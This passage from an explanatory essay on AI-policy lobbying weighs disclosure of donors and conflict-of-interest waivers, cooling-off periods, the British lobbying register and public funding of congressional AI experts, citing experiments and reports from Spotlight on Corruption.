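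Disclosure can also change how people respond to an advertisement. In an experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group was less effective when people learned who had paid for it. That suggests voters might discount some of Build American AI's advertisements if they knew its donors. But members of Congress already know roughly who pays for the best-known AI groups, so they might learn little from a list of names.

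Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. An adviser with a published waiver could similarly feel free to argue for policies that favor his investments, though officials who meet the same lobbyists for years may be better at spotting exaggeration than people guessing at coins.

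Extending the British register to in-house lobbyists would allow a better test of whether registration reduces meetings with ministers. Consultants have had to register since the 2014 Act took effect, so researchers could compare how often each group met ministers before and after the extension. If in-house lobbyists met ministers less often afterward while consultants didn't, the register probably caused the drop. Researchers would also have to check that the lobbying had not moved to people the register didn't cover.

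### Remedies that go further

Publishing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. If Sacks's waivers had listed the exact value of every investment, he would still have owned them while he advised Trump. Requiring him to divest, or sell them, would have ended the conflict, but he might have refused the job. Disclosure is a weaker remedy but places a much smaller burden on the official.

Longer cooling-off periods address a different problem: the contacts and inside knowledge that officials take to a new employer. The commission asked the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions, including some against companies that hire former officials, but did not call outright for a legally enforceable system. It had heard evidence that the British rules would be enforceable only with criminal penalties, and it feared that harsh rules would keep talented people out of government. Spotlight on Corruption replied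 that the government arguably shouldn't employ people put off by fair and clear rules. That argument is persuasive for a minister, but less so for an AI researcher whom the government needs for two years and who can easily find work elsewhere.

Records can also expose unequal access without correcting it. Spotlight found that 92% of the Department for Business and Trade's meetings under the last Conservative government were with corporations and 2% with civil society groups. Publishing every meeting online the next day would not have changed those shares. Spotlight wants ministers to seek out groups they rarely hear from and to make more use of citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue and make recommendations.

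Public funding could reduce the need for donors and companies to supply expertise. Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding them in 1995. At the rates Horizon pays its mid-career fellows, 20 AI experts would cost Congress about $3 million a year, less than Meta spends on lobbying in two months. They would depend on politicians, rather than outside funders, for their budget. Government experts can lose their independence too. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the American centre for testing AI models from publishing its assessments.
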